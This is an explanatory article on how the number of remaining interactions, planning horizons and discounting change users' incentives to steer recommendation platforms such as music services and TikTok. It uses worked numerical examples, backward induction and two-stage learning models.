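# How the time horizon changes users' incentives to behave strategically on recommendation platforms

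## What does it mean for a user to behave strategically towards a recommendation platform?

Recommendation platforms such as Instagram, YouTube and Spotify choose what to show each user partly based on what that user did before, and a user who knows this may change her behavior to influence later recommendations. Suppose a cat video appears in her feed. She would enjoy it, but she scrolls past because she expects one click to fill her feed with cat videos, and she likes most other videos better. Researchers call such a user strategic, or forward-looking, as opposed to a naive user, who clicks on whatever she enjoys. Skipping the video only makes sense if she will use the platform long enough to see the better feed, so her incentive depends on the time horizon, which is roughly how much more she will use the platform.

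Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) use the cat video in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* to illustrate a formal definition of strategic behaviour. Users report similar behaviour in interviews. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and 20 mentioned ignoring or swiping past posts to shape their feed. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback" because it looks like ordinary browsing but is meant to influence the platform. Most of the skipped posts bored these users, so they gave up little by skipping them. In the cat video example, the user gives up some payoff now to change what the platform recommends later, which we call steering.

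Elsewhere in machine learning, "strategic" has a slightly different sense. It often describes someone who adjusts an application to get a favorable one-off decision, such as approval for a loan. A user of a recommendation platform, by contrast, usually wants the platform to get her tastes right, and she uses it repeatedly.

### The repeated interaction

In the model that Cen and colleagues use, a user and a platform meet T times. At interaction t the platform recommends an item Zₜ, say a song. The user responds with a behaviour Bₜ, which can bundle several actions together: listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like" is one behaviour, and listening for five seconds and pressing "dislike" is another. She then receives a payoff U(Zₜ, Bₜ), a number for what that response to that item is worth to her. The pair joins the history

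Hₜ = {(Z₁, B₁), …, (Zₜ, Bₜ)},

and the platform's algorithm, written A, turns this history into the next recommendation, Zₜ₊₁.

Each response gives the user an immediate payoff and adds to the record the platform uses to choose later recommendations. Some responses differ only in their effect on the record. If she has already heard a song, pressing "like" or "dislike" may change what plays next without changing how much she enjoyed it. A strategic user can therefore use these buttons to influence recommendations without giving up any enjoyment. In the stricter sense, she steers the platform only when she chooses a response that is worse for her today because it improves the record.

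### The naive and the strategic policy

A policy, π, is a rule that assigns a response to every possible recommendation (or a set of probabilities, if the user sometimes varies her response). The naive policy picks the response with the highest immediate payoff:

π(Zₜ) = arg max U(Zₜ, B), over all behaviours B.

The strategic policy is the rule with the highest expected total payoff over all T interactions:

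π = arg max E[ Σ U(Zₜ, Bₜ) ], over all policies π, with the sum running from t = 1 to t = T.

E is the expected value over the histories that the policy and the algorithm can produce together. Changing the policy changes the record, which in turn changes the later items Z₂, Z₃ and so on. When T = 1, there are no later items to influence, so the two policies are the same.

The algorithm A and the horizon T affect only the strategic policy. A naive user responds to the cat video the same way even if she learns that the platform has rewritten its algorithm or that she will be leaving tomorrow. A strategic user may cut the video short if she thinks the platform tracks how long she watches, or watch to the end without reacting if she thinks it counts only likes and comments. Two people with identical tastes can therefore produce quite different data. Cen and colleagues studied both dependencies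 in a music-player experiment that varied what listeners believed about the algorithm and whether recommendations would follow.

The A in the strategic policy is the algorithm as the user imagines it, and she may be wrong. If she withholds her "like" from a cat video to avoid seeing more of them, but the platform measures viewing time instead, she has behaved strategically even though she will still be shown cat videos. Li and colleagues interviewed someone who had moved on from one anime series to another and searched for the new one to tell the platform so, but her feed was still full of the old one. Cen and colleagues treat the user's belief as fixed throughout and don't specify how she forms it. This keeps the definition simple, but it means that "strategic" describes what the user is trying to do, whether or not it works.

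The definition also cannot express a taste for variety, because the payoff U depends on one item and one response at a time. The model therefore excludes a user who likes cat videos best but would tire of the fortieth in a row. The user in the example fits only because she prefers many other videos to cat videos on every single occasion.

### The assumption that behaviour does not depend on the algorithm

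Platforms commonly treat their users as naive. They assume that a user's response to an item depends only on the item and her tastes, not on the algorithm that selected it. This assumption is called exogeneity. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) illustrates it with a skipped YouTube video. If behaviour is exogenous, the user would have skipped the video whichever algorithm had recommended it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to her taste and recommend accordingly.

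A user's behaviour can be exogenous and still be hard to interpret. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) points out that a person may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her or because she is checking whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably separate these motives. A naive user could have any of them. Strategic behaviour adds a different problem, because a strategic user would respond differently if the platform changed its algorithm, even if her motives stayed the same.

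The 2023 paper illustrates the problem with a platform that sorts films into horror and comedy. In a version with made-up numbers, there are ten films of each kind, and the user likes six of the horror films and five of the comedies. The platform can classify her as a horror fan, a comedy fan or someone who clicks on anything, and it earns 1 for every click. If she is naive, she clicks on all eleven films she likes, so the platform classifies her as someone who clicks on anything and recommends an even mixture, of which she likes 55%. If she is strategic, she clicks only on the horror films she likes. The platform then classifies her as a horror fan and recommends almost only horror, of which she likes 60%. This is better for both her and the platform, which now gets 0.6 clicks per recommendation instead of 0.55.

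Her strategic behavior can mislead the platform when it forecasts the effect of a change to its algorithm. Suppose it considers a filter against toxic content that happens to suppress the six horror films she likes and the five comedies she dislikes. Its record shows that she clicks steadily on horror and not on comedy. The platform treats all horror films as alike, so it expects her to keep clicking on the four that remain. It also recommends an occasional film at random, and since more of these would now be comedies, it forecasts a slight fall in clicks. In fact, she would respond to the new algorithm by clicking only on comedies. The platform would then reclassify her and fill her feed with the five comedies she likes. She would click on nearly every recommendation, so her clicks would rise instead of falling.

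Cen and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur whenever each category holds at least four items. For any such division, some combination of tastes and filter will fool the platform, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms. They also show that giving the platform a richer set of user types can lower its payoff, because the extra type may take away the response that had been getting the user a good feed.

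A more everyday example occurs when platforms test a new algorithm against an old one. As Cen and colleagues note in the 2024 paper, users may click "like" more often under the new algorithm because they like its recommendations less and want to steer it towards something else. The usual conclusion from such an increase is that users prefer the new algorithm, but the number of clicks is the same in either case.

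The two policies above describe a user who wants a better feed for herself and whose recommendations depend only on her own record. Real recommendations also draw on what other people do. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) discusses a behavior that neither policy covers, in which users engage with a type of content because they want the platform to show it to others.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

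A second example makes the future easier to quantify. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes a user who wants a music service to play calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs hold her attention and distract her from the work. In the evening she might want to hear only that singer, but her aim stays the same while she works.

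Let a distracting song be worth 0.8 to her, calm music 1, and declining a song 0. The platform plays the singer. A naive user listens, since 0.8 is more than nothing, and the platform takes this as a reason to play the singer again. A strategic user considers declining. She would lose 0.8 now and gain 0.2 on every later occasion when calm music plays in place of the singer, so whether declining pays depends on how many such occasions she can expect and how much she cares about them. (In Shirali's own model an impulsive side of the user decides how long she listens. The simplified example does without it.)

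"Horizon" can refer to at least four quantities here. The table gives the value of each as the third song starts in a working session of ten songs.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value at the third song |
|---|---|---|
| Total interactions | T | 10 |
| Interactions left, counting the present one | n = T − t + 1 | 8 |
| Planning horizon: future interactions the user takes into account | P | 2 |
| Discount factor: share of its weight that a payoff keeps with each step into the future | γ | 0.9 |

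T and n describe the session, with T staying at 10 and n falling by one with every song. P and γ describe the user, who considers only the present song and the next two, and multiplies each payoff by 0.9 for every song that separates it from the present. At song three, she therefore gives songs three, four and five weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and ignores songs six to ten, although she will hear them. At song nine, she considers only songs nine and ten because the session ends after song ten.

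*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) models a ten-round trust game between two players with a formula that separates the length of the game, the player's planning horizon and the discount factor. A payoff has no weight if it falls after the end of the game or beyond the player's planning horizon. Otherwise, the discount factor sets its weight. The distinction mattered in practice, since earlier analyses of the same game had modelled players as planning only two rounds ahead because deeper planning took too much computation.

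The strategic user of the 2024 definition is an extreme case because she considers all T interactions and weights them equally, which amounts to γ = 1. If a real user does not steer, her behaviour alone does not show whether the session is short, she is not looking ahead to its end, or she looks ahead but gives later interactions little weight.

The discount factor γ can represent either a user's impatience or the chance that she stops using the platform. In the second reading, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) sets out for decision problems in general, a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step gives the same sums as an endless one with discounting. If the worker has a one-in-ten chance of closing the app after each song, she can expect to hear ten songs, counting the present one. Shirali calls this number, 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon,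 and people also use it for impatient users. It is a less strict limit than P, because with γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is ten, yet a song ten steps ahead still carries about 35% of the weight of the present one.

When a session has a fixed length, the user's best response to the same song can also change as the end approaches. With constant discounting and no last interaction, a rule that ignores time is usually good enough. Under the 2024 definition, the user chooses her policy once, before the first song. But the description of each recommendation can include everything that came before, so she can count the songs and plan to respond differently late in the session. If the tenth and last song is by the singer again, n is 1, and she listens however patient she is.

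## How does the number of interactions left change the incentive?

When a user knows which interaction is the last, she can work out her best plan by backward induction. She first decides what she will do at the last interaction, then uses that to decide what to do at the second-to-last, and so on back to the present.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the user knows how many songs remain and knows the platform's algorithm, which doesn't change. She also gives every remaining song equal weight, so γ = 1 and her planning horizon reaches the end of the session. Discounting or a delay in the platform's reaction would change the thresholds below. Backward induction is a standard method, but the break-even formulas and music-service figures in this section are derivations for this example, not published results.

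### Working backwards from the last song

In the simplest version of the example, the platform drops the singer for good after one refusal (k = 1) and plays calm music from the next song on. With one song left, there are no later recommendations to improve, so she listens for 0.8, as a naive user would. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) makes the same point about sequential decisions in general, that acting myopically is optimal when the horizon is a single step.

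With two songs left, declining gives her 0 now and 1 at the last song. Listening gives her 0.8 twice, which is better. The table continues the calculation. In the second column, she listens to the current song and then makes the best choice at every later one.

| Songs left (n) | Total if she listens now | Total if she declines now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | Listen |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | Listen |
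| 3 | 2.4 | 2 | Listen |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3 | Listen |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4 | Either |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5 | Decline |
| 7 | 5.8 | 6 | Decline |
| 8 | 6.8 | 7 | Decline |

The row for seven songs shows why she shouldn't put off declining. If she listens now, she will want to decline the next song, and she ends up with 5.8. If she declines straight away, she gets 6. She loses 0.2 by waiting because she hears the singer once more in place of one calm song.

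The same method works when the platform needs several refusals. Let Vⱼ(n) be the highest total she can get with n songs left and j refusals still to make. Let rₐ be the value of the item she is being shown and r_b the value of the one she wants. Once the feed has changed, she gets r_b every time:

V₀(n) = n · r_b.

Before that, she chooses the better of two options:

Vⱼ(n) = max{ rₐ + Vⱼ(n − 1), Vⱼ₋₁(n − 1) }, with Vⱼ(0) = 0.

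The user can listen, which yields rₐ but leaves the number of refusals needed for the better feed unchanged, or decline, which yields nothing but reduces that number by one. An equation like this, which expresses the value of a problem in terms of the value of what remains after one step, is called a Bellman equation.

### Steering as an investment

Since delay never helps, the user only needs to compare two plans. If she starts declining now, she gets nothing for k songs and r_b for each of the remaining n − k. If she never declines, she gets rₐ for all n songs. Steering pays when

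(n − k) · r_b > n · rₐ,

which is the same as

n > k · r_b / (r_b − rₐ).

With values of 0.8 and 1, the threshold is 5 songs for k = 1 and 15 songs for k = 3. For example, when k = 3 and 20 songs are left, steering gives her a total of 17, compared with 16 for listening to the singer throughout. With 10 songs left, steering gives her 7, compared with 8 for listening to the singer.

Each refusal lowers her utility by 0.8, and each calm song she later hears in place of the singer raises it by 0.2, so it takes four calm songs to make up for one refusal. The refusal itself also uses up one song, so the threshold rises by five songs for every refusal the platform requires.

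The threshold depends heavily on how much she likes the item she is trying to get rid of. The next table keeps her liking for the better item at 1 and varies her liking for the other.

| Value of the unwanted item (rₐ) | Threshold for k = 1 | Threshold for k = 3 | Threshold for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60 | 200 |

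A user who is bored by an item can benefit from steering the platform away from it, even in a short session. This fits the interviews with users of Chinese platforms, who mostly described skipping posts they had little interest in. But to steer the platform away from a song worth 0.95, she would have to give up nearly a full song's enjoyment for a gain of 0.05 per song, and with k = 10 she would need more than 200 songs to come out ahead.

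#### Why a user who starts doesn't stop

Suppose a user has 16 songs left and the platform needs three refusals. The threshold is 15, so she declines. She then has 15 songs left and two refusals to go, for which the threshold is 10. After the second refusal, she has 14 songs left and the threshold is 5, so her margin has grown from one song to nine. Each refusal reduces the number of songs left, n, by one and the threshold by r_b / (r_b − rₐ), which is more than one if the unwanted item has any value to her. Therefore, if the first refusal was worthwhile, so are the remaining ones the platform needs.

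Sometimes a user should finish a series of refusals that she shouldn't have started. With ten songs left and three refusals needed to get the feed she wants, she should listen. If she declines twice anyway, she has eight songs left and needs only one more refusal. Declining again gives her 7 from there, while listening gives her 6.4. The first two refusals were a mistake, but she can't get those songs back, so they shouldn't affect what she does next.

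All of this assumes that she knows k. A user who keeps expecting the next refusal to be the last one needed can lose a lot, even though each refusal is sensible given what she believes. Suppose a platform ignores her refusals entirely during a session of ten songs. She declines the first song because she expects 9 from declining and 8 from listening. When the singer comes on again, she expects one more refusal to work, and with nine songs left that still seems worthwhile. She gives up only when five songs remain. Having declined the other five, she ends the session with 4, half of what a naive user gets.

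#### When each refusal helps a little

The music service changes its recommendations all at once, after the kth refusal. On other platforms, each refusal may improve the terms a little, and the horizon then determines how many refusals are worth making.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a case like this in online advertising. A seller offers advertising space to the same buyer over T rounds and announces in advance how it will set the price. In one of the paper's algorithms, the price starts at 1, falls by a fixed proportion whenever the buyer rejects it, and otherwise stays the same. A buyer can therefore reject prices she is willing to pay in order to get lower ones later.

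Suppose each space is worth 0.8 to the buyer and every rejection halves the price. A naive buyer rejects the opening price of 1, which is more than the space is worth to her, and accepts 0.5 from then on. With three rounds in total, a strategic buyer does the same. With ten rounds, she rejects 0.5 and 0.25 as well and buys at 0.125 for the remaining seven rounds. This gives her a surplus of 4.725, compared with 2.7 for the naive buyer. With 100 rounds, it is worth rejecting five acceptable prices instead of two. (These figures apply the published algorithm to a buyer who doesn't discount.)

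Amin and colleagues prove that once the buyer accepts a price, she accepts every later one, so all her rejections come first. In their proof, a buyer who accepted a price and then rejected the next one could do better by swapping the two decisions, because she would then buy at a lower price. The same swap works for the songs. They also observe that a buyer with a short horizon cannot manipulate the seller this way, because she can't bear the short-term loss.

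#### How many refusals do real platforms need?

TikTok's feed also changes gradually. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to build up viewing histories that showed an interest in cooking videos, then copied those histories to new accounts to compare different responses from the same starting point. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped every cooking video, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested".

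We can use these percentages to estimate roughly whether steering would have benefited the user. Suppose a cooking video is worth 0.8 to her, a skipped one is worth nothing and whatever replaces it is worth 1. If she keeps watching, she sees 61 cooking videos out of 200. If she skips them, she is still shown 32 and loses 25.6 by skipping those. Other videos replace the remaining 29, and she gains 0.2 on each, or 5.8 in total. After 200 videos she is about 20 behind, and she catches up only if the share of cooking videos keeps falling.

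The "Not interested" button gives a much better result, partly because it works faster and partly because users give up less by using it. The accounts that used it watched each cooking video before pressing the button, so a person who did the same would lose no enjoyment. She would see about 10 cooking videos instead of 61, and the replacements would put her about 10 ahead.

The formula can take this into account. If declining an item still gives the user a payoff of c, steering pays when

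n > k · (r_b − c) / (r_b − rₐ).

For a song worth 0.8, listening to half of it and then skipping might be worth 0.4, which lowers the threshold from five songs per refusal to three. If she can hear the whole song and then press a button, c is 0.8 and the threshold is k, so she gains from any song that remains after the feed changes. She is no longer steering in the strict sense, since she gives up nothing, although finding and pressing the button takes some effort. On TikTok, the button is in the "Share" menu or appears after a long press on the video.

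An older audit of YouTube suggests that the number of refusals needed also depends on the topic and the part of the site. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic, then try to remove the topic from their recommendations by repeating one method 40 times. Using "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average. Far-right videos fell from 18% of recommendations to zero, but videos from the political left fell only from 28% to 10%.

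Liu and colleagues collected recommendations only before and after the 40 rounds, so they couldn't tell how many refusals it took to have an effect. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations next to a video. A user who mostly follows those recommendations would have little reason to use the button, however long she expects to stay.

### Restraint as maintenance

In the examples so far, the user makes her sacrifices early and enjoys the results later. She may also start with a feed she likes and have to protect it. For example, watching the cat video would make a good feed slightly worse from then on.

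Let a click give her v now and lower every later payoff by h. With n interactions left, n − 1 of them come after the present one, so the click costs her h(n − 1) in total. She holds back while

h(n − 1) > v.

With v = 1 and h = 0.1, she doesn't click while n is greater than 11. At n = 11, clicking gains her 1 and loses her 1, and once n falls to 10, she clicks every time. In a session of 20 such videos, she skips the first nine, is indifferent about the tenth and clicks on the last ten.

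This plan gains her 5.5 compared with never clicking. The click at the last video adds 1, the one before it 0.9, and so on down to 0.1 for the earliest. A naive user clicks on all 20 videos and gains only 1 in total, because her early clicks do more harm than good. In a session of 30 videos, she would end up 13.5 worse off than if she had never clicked.

The calculation treats every click as equally harmful, but once a feed contains only cat videos, another click does no further harm. If early clicks do most of the harm, a user with a nearly perfect feed has more reason to hold back than one whose feed is already full of them. Some platforms also let users edit their viewing history. In the YouTube audit, deleting watched videos from the history cut homepage recommendations on the topic by 77% on average. A user who can delete a video after watching it gets v while avoiding much of h.

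#### Letting go near the end

Software agents trained by trial and error show the same pattern of holding back and then acting at the end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small game called the Last Moment problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 at every remaining step. The best plan is to stay put until the final step and then jump. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this plan, so its best option is never to jump.

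They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a fixed time. When it was told how much time remained, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end. It fell over, but too late for the fall to reduce the distance it travelled.

Pardo and colleagues point out that this would be a bad plan if the simulation continued. The same problem arises for a user who treats the end of a session as the end of the interaction. If the music service keeps a record of tonight's songs, the last song before she closes the app can still affect what it recommends tomorrow. In the formulas, n therefore has to include every later recommendation that the record will affect. A ten-song session is a ten-song problem only if the platform starts afresh afterwards or she never comes back.

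#### Why protecting a feed can be easier than repairing it

On a real platform, a user may have to change the feed and then keep it that way. Kaplan and colleagues followed their accounts for another 200 videos and had some of them start watching the unwanted topic again. They counted a relapse when such an account was shown significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept refusing it. Among accounts that had previously skipped the topic, all five relapsed for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Relapse was less common among accounts that had used "Not interested", with two of five relapsing for cooking, two of five for fitness and one of five for sports betting.

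In the singer example, the user's best choice also depends on what is already in her feed. Suppose three refusals remove the singer's songs, but one later appears anyway, and listening to it brings all of them back. With ten songs left, the user gets 9 in total if she declines that song and 8 if she listens, so she declines. Another user has the same tastes and ten songs left, but her feed is still full of the singer. She would need three refusals to change it, which would give her 7 in total, so she listens and gets 8.

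The threshold for protecting a good feed is 5 songs left, and the threshold for creating one is 15, so a user with 6 to 14 songs left will protect a good feed but won't repair a bad one. The thresholds differ because one response is enough to lose the good feed, while regaining it takes three. On TikTok, the relapsing accounts watched the topic repeatedly, so a single lapse may well do less damage there than in this example.

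### Why the last step does not undo the earlier ones

The user always acts naively at the last song. This might seem to imply that she has no reason to steer at the song before it either, and so on back to the first song.

She steers to get better songs, not to be able to steer again later, and the record affects how good the last song is. She listens to that song either way, but she gets 1 if it is calm music and 0.8 if it is by the singer, so the earlier refusal still gains her 0.2. Each further song between the refusal and the end adds another 0.2, so with enough songs the total exceeds what she lost by refusing.

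The incentive also depends on the platform following a fixed rule. It plays calm music after k refusals, even with one song left. In games between two players who both plan ahead, a known ending can cause cooperation to unravel from the last round backwards, because each player changes her behaviour in anticipation of what the other will do. A fixed algorithm responds only to what the user has already done, so if she plans to click freely on the last ten videos, it won't make her feed worse in advance.

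For the same reason, her incentive shrinks gradually in the maintenance example. A click lowers her later payoffs by 1.9 with 20 videos left, by 0.5 with six left and by 0.1 with two left. This loss falls below the value of the click well before the last video, but reaches zero only at the last video.

### A policy chosen before the first song

Backward induction usually produces a plan that changes over time. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that when a problem has a fixed number of stages, the optimal decision rule generally depends on the stage. The user who watches cat videos only towards the end of a session follows a time-dependent policy, whereas a stationary policy gives the same response to the same item whenever it appears.

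In the 2024 definition by Cen and colleagues, the user chooses a stationary policy before the first song. If an "item" is just a song, she has to treat the singer the same way at song 1 and song 20.

When steering is an investment, the user loses nothing by being limited to a stationary policy. Always declining the singer and always listening to calm music gives her the same total as the best time-dependent plan, because the singer disappears after k refusals. With k = 3, she adopts this policy if the session has more than 15 songs. Otherwise, she always listens to both.

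When restraint is maintenance, the difference is large. With v = 1 and h = 0.1, a stationary user has to choose between clicking on every video and clicking on none. Clicking on all of them gives her

T · v − h · T(T − 1)/2,

which is positive when T is less than 1 + 2v/h, or 21. In a session of 20 videos, she therefore clicks on all of them and gains 1. In a session of 30, she clicks on none and gains 0. A user who keeps track of time gains 5.5 in both sessions. Clicking at random with a fixed probability doesn't help the stationary user, since it only scales her gain or loss from clicking every time.

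In the 20-video session, the stationary user looks ahead over the whole session but still behaves exactly like a naive user. She clicks on the first video even though the click gains her only 1 now and loses her 1.9 later, because her rule applies equally to this click and the profitable ones near the end. On balance, she benefits from following the rule.

Li, Wang and Yang give a simple example of how much a decision-maker can lose by following a stationary rule. She has H steps. At each one she can stay and receive 1/H, or leave and receive 1, after which she gets nothing. She gets 1 in total whether she always stays or leaves immediately. If she stays until the last step and then leaves, she gets 2 − 1/H, which is almost twice as much when H is large. With ten steps, she gets 1.9 instead of 1.

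A standard way to make a time-dependent plan formally stationary is to include the time in the description of the situation, as *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) explains. "The singer at song 3" and "the singer at song 19" then count as different items, so a rule that assigns one response to each item can still treat them differently. Cen and colleagues rely on this in a footnote, where they say that considering only stationary policies loses no generality because the description of a recommendation can contain the history. The history shows how much time has passed, which is enough if the time limit never varies, as Pardo and colleagues note.

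The footnote is correct, but the two readings of the definition predict different behaviour. If the item is only the song, the user's willingness to hold back depends on the length of the whole session and stays constant within it. If the item includes the history, her willingness can also decline as the session goes on. An experiment that gives two groups different horizons and compares their average behaviour can show that the horizon matters, but not whether willingness declines within a session. Testing that would require comparing how the same person responds to similar items early and late in a session whose length she knows.

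The stationary policy makes more sense in the 2023 model that the later paper adapts. In that model, by Cen and colleagues, the platform first commits to its algorithm. The user then chooses one way of responding to each item and judges it by her limiting payoff, which is her payoff per interaction once the platform's beliefs about her have settled. The interactions never end, so n never falls and she has no reason to change her behaviour. The horror fan who ignores the five comedies she likes can keep ignoring them forever. If she knew her subscription was about to end, she would do better to watch them.

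## What happens when the platform learns first and recommends afterwards?

Steering takes at least two interactions, and *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reduces the relationship between user and platform to two stages. In the first, called the cold start, the platform has no information about a new user and shows her a mixture of items. In the second, it recommends the type of item it estimates she likes best.

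The model gives the second stage a weight, which represents the time horizon, because the two stages may not count equally. In the singer example, it took four later songs to make up for one refusal, so the user would have no reason to decline if the second stage were worth only one song.

Learning first also changes where the platform's rule comes from. So far we have taken the rule as given, for example "three refusals remove the singer". Now the platform chooses the rule that works best for the users it appears to have, so one user's incentive to steer depends on what the others do.

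### How the two stages work

The platform first commits to a policy, a rule that turns every possible record of consumption into a recommendation. Knowing this policy, each user chooses a consumption plan, which sets the share of each type of item she will consume when the platform offers it. The platform sees only how many items of each type she consumed, which depends partly on chance. It applies the policy to these counts and recommends one type of item from then on.

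The number of items of each type that the user consumes follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that have many chances to happen but are unlikely each time. If the platform offers items of type j at rate pⱼ and the user consumes a share aⱼ of them, she consumes pⱼaⱼ on average, and the chance that she consumes none is e^(−pⱼaⱼ). If the rate is one third, even a user who consumes every item she is offered of her favourite type has a 72% chance of having none in her record.

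Consuming an item she likes is worth 1 to her, consuming one she dislikes is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. If she likes a share θⱼ of the items of type j, her expected payoff from the cold start is

Σ pⱼ (2 min{θⱼ, aⱼ} − aⱼ), summed over all types j.

This is highest when she consumes exactly what she likes (aⱼ = θⱼ). Someone who likes 80% of jazz songs but plays all of them gets 0.6 per song offered instead of 0.8.

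In the second stage, she gets w · θₓ if the platform recommends type x. The weight w equals δ/(1 − δ), where δ is a discount factor like γ. It is the total discounted weight of an endless series of later recommendations, so it equals the effective horizon minus one for the present interaction. With δ = 2/3, w is 2.

The platform's payoff is the same as the user's in both stages. It has no advertising to sell and no reason to keep her listening to songs she dislikes.

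### A platform that anticipates steering and one that doesn't

Haupt and colleagues compare two equilibria, situations in which the platform doesn't want to change its policy and users don't want to change their plans. The Stackelberg equilibrium is named after an economic model in which one firm moves first and another responds. In this equilibrium, the platform knows how tastes vary across the population, anticipates how users will respond to each policy, and commits to the best one.

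In the naive platform equilibrium, the platform assumes that users consume exactly what they like. If jazz fans never play hits, it concludes that they don't like hits. But the users know its policy and respond strategically. The platform's model of their preferences fits the data perfectly, so the platform can't detect its mistake from the data.

Haupt and colleagues prove that users won't all behave naively in this second equilibrium if w is large enough. The result requires that the platform recommends at least two types of item, that no user is indifferent between them, and that every user likes some but not all items of each type. In the proof, a user stops consuming type j during the cold start. She loses at most θⱼ, but improves her odds of getting her favourite type, which gains her some amount C for each unit of the later weight w. Steering therefore benefits her once w · C is greater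 than θⱼ. Some groups may still behave naively because their odds hardly improve.

Sharing the same goal doesn't remove the incentive to behave strategically, because the platform still has to guess what the user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this in an earlier model with one human and one robot. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, and the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

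When the platform learns first and recommends afterwards, a user who steers it is simply teaching it well. A recommendation platform applies one policy to many people with different tastes, so each user has to worry that it will mistake them for someone else.

### Why a small minority exaggerates

Suppose a music service has rock fans and jazz fans. In the cold start it offers rock, hits and jazz, each at a rate of one third. Everyone likes every hit. Rock fans like all rock and no jazz, and jazz fans like no rock. The service then gives each listener either a rock station or a jazz station, with w = 2. (This adapts an example by Haupt and colleagues. The original has slips in its algebra, including a formula that can make the "minority" about 58% of users, so the figures below are new calculations.)

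Suppose jazz fans make up 10% of listeners and like 80% of the jazz songs they hear. Only jazz fans play jazz, so one jazz song in a listening history identifies a jazz fan. A history without jazz most likely belongs to a rock fan, because rock fans are far more common. The service therefore recommends the jazz station only to listeners whose history includes jazz.

A jazz fan who plays only the jazz songs she likes has a 23.4% chance of getting the jazz station. If she plays every jazz song, her chance rises to 28.3%. Playing the songs she dislikes lowers her utility by 0.067, but the better chance of getting the station raises it by 0.079, so she plays them all. Haupt and colleagues describe this as behaving more stereotypically than her real tastes would lead her to.

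### Why jazz fans might avoid hits

Hits made no difference in that example because both groups played them equally often. Now suppose that jazz fans make up 45% of listeners, like every jazz song, and all avoid hits during the cold start. A record with hits but no jazz then belongs to a rock fan. An empty record has a 53% chance of belonging to a jazz fan, because rock fans play two types of song and are less likely to have an empty record. The service therefore gives the jazz station to anyone whose record contains jazz or is empty.

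With this policy, a jazz fan has two options worth comparing:

| Plan in the cold start | Payoff in the cold start | Chance of the jazz station | Later payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play jazz and hits | 0.67 | 80% | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Play only jazz | 0.33 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.33 |

If she plays hits, there is a 20% chance that her record will contain a hit but no jazz, and the service will then classify her as a rock fan. She can avoid this by giving up hits she would have enjoyed, which leaves her better off only if w is above 1.64. With a single later song of equal weight, w is 1, so she would play the hits.

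The pattern sustains itself because playing hits counts against a jazz fan only if other jazz fans avoid them. If all jazz fans played hits, the service would learn nothing from those plays and would ignore them, so no individual would have a reason to avoid them. Both patterns are equilibria in this example, and the model doesn't determine which one will arise.

A longer cold start makes avoiding hits much less attractive. In the next table, the groups are the same, but the service offers each type more often.

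| Average number of songs offered of each type | Chance of being taken for a rock fan if she plays hits | Payoff lost by avoiding hits | Weight w needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20% | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 23% | 1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 5% | 3 | 63 |

When the first stage offers more songs, avoiding hits means giving up more of them. The jazz fan also becomes so likely to play some jazz that playing hits would hardly mislead the service. Her incentive to avoid hits therefore depends on how long the second stage is compared with the first. Avoiding hits is most plausible when a platform draws lasting conclusions from very little evidence. However, a longer cold start allows the pattern to arise in smaller groups. When users are offered an average of one song of each type, a minority of 27% is large enough for an empty record to suggest a jazz fan.

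### Who gains and who loses

The next table compares three outcomes for the population with 45% jazz fans, using the original short cold start. In the third, the service also has a hits station and gives it to everyone.

| Outcome | Jazz fans | Rock fans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz fans avoid hits | 2.33 | 1.64 | 1.95 |
| Everyone plays what they like | 1.23 | 2.67 | 2.02 |
| Everyone gets a hits station | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

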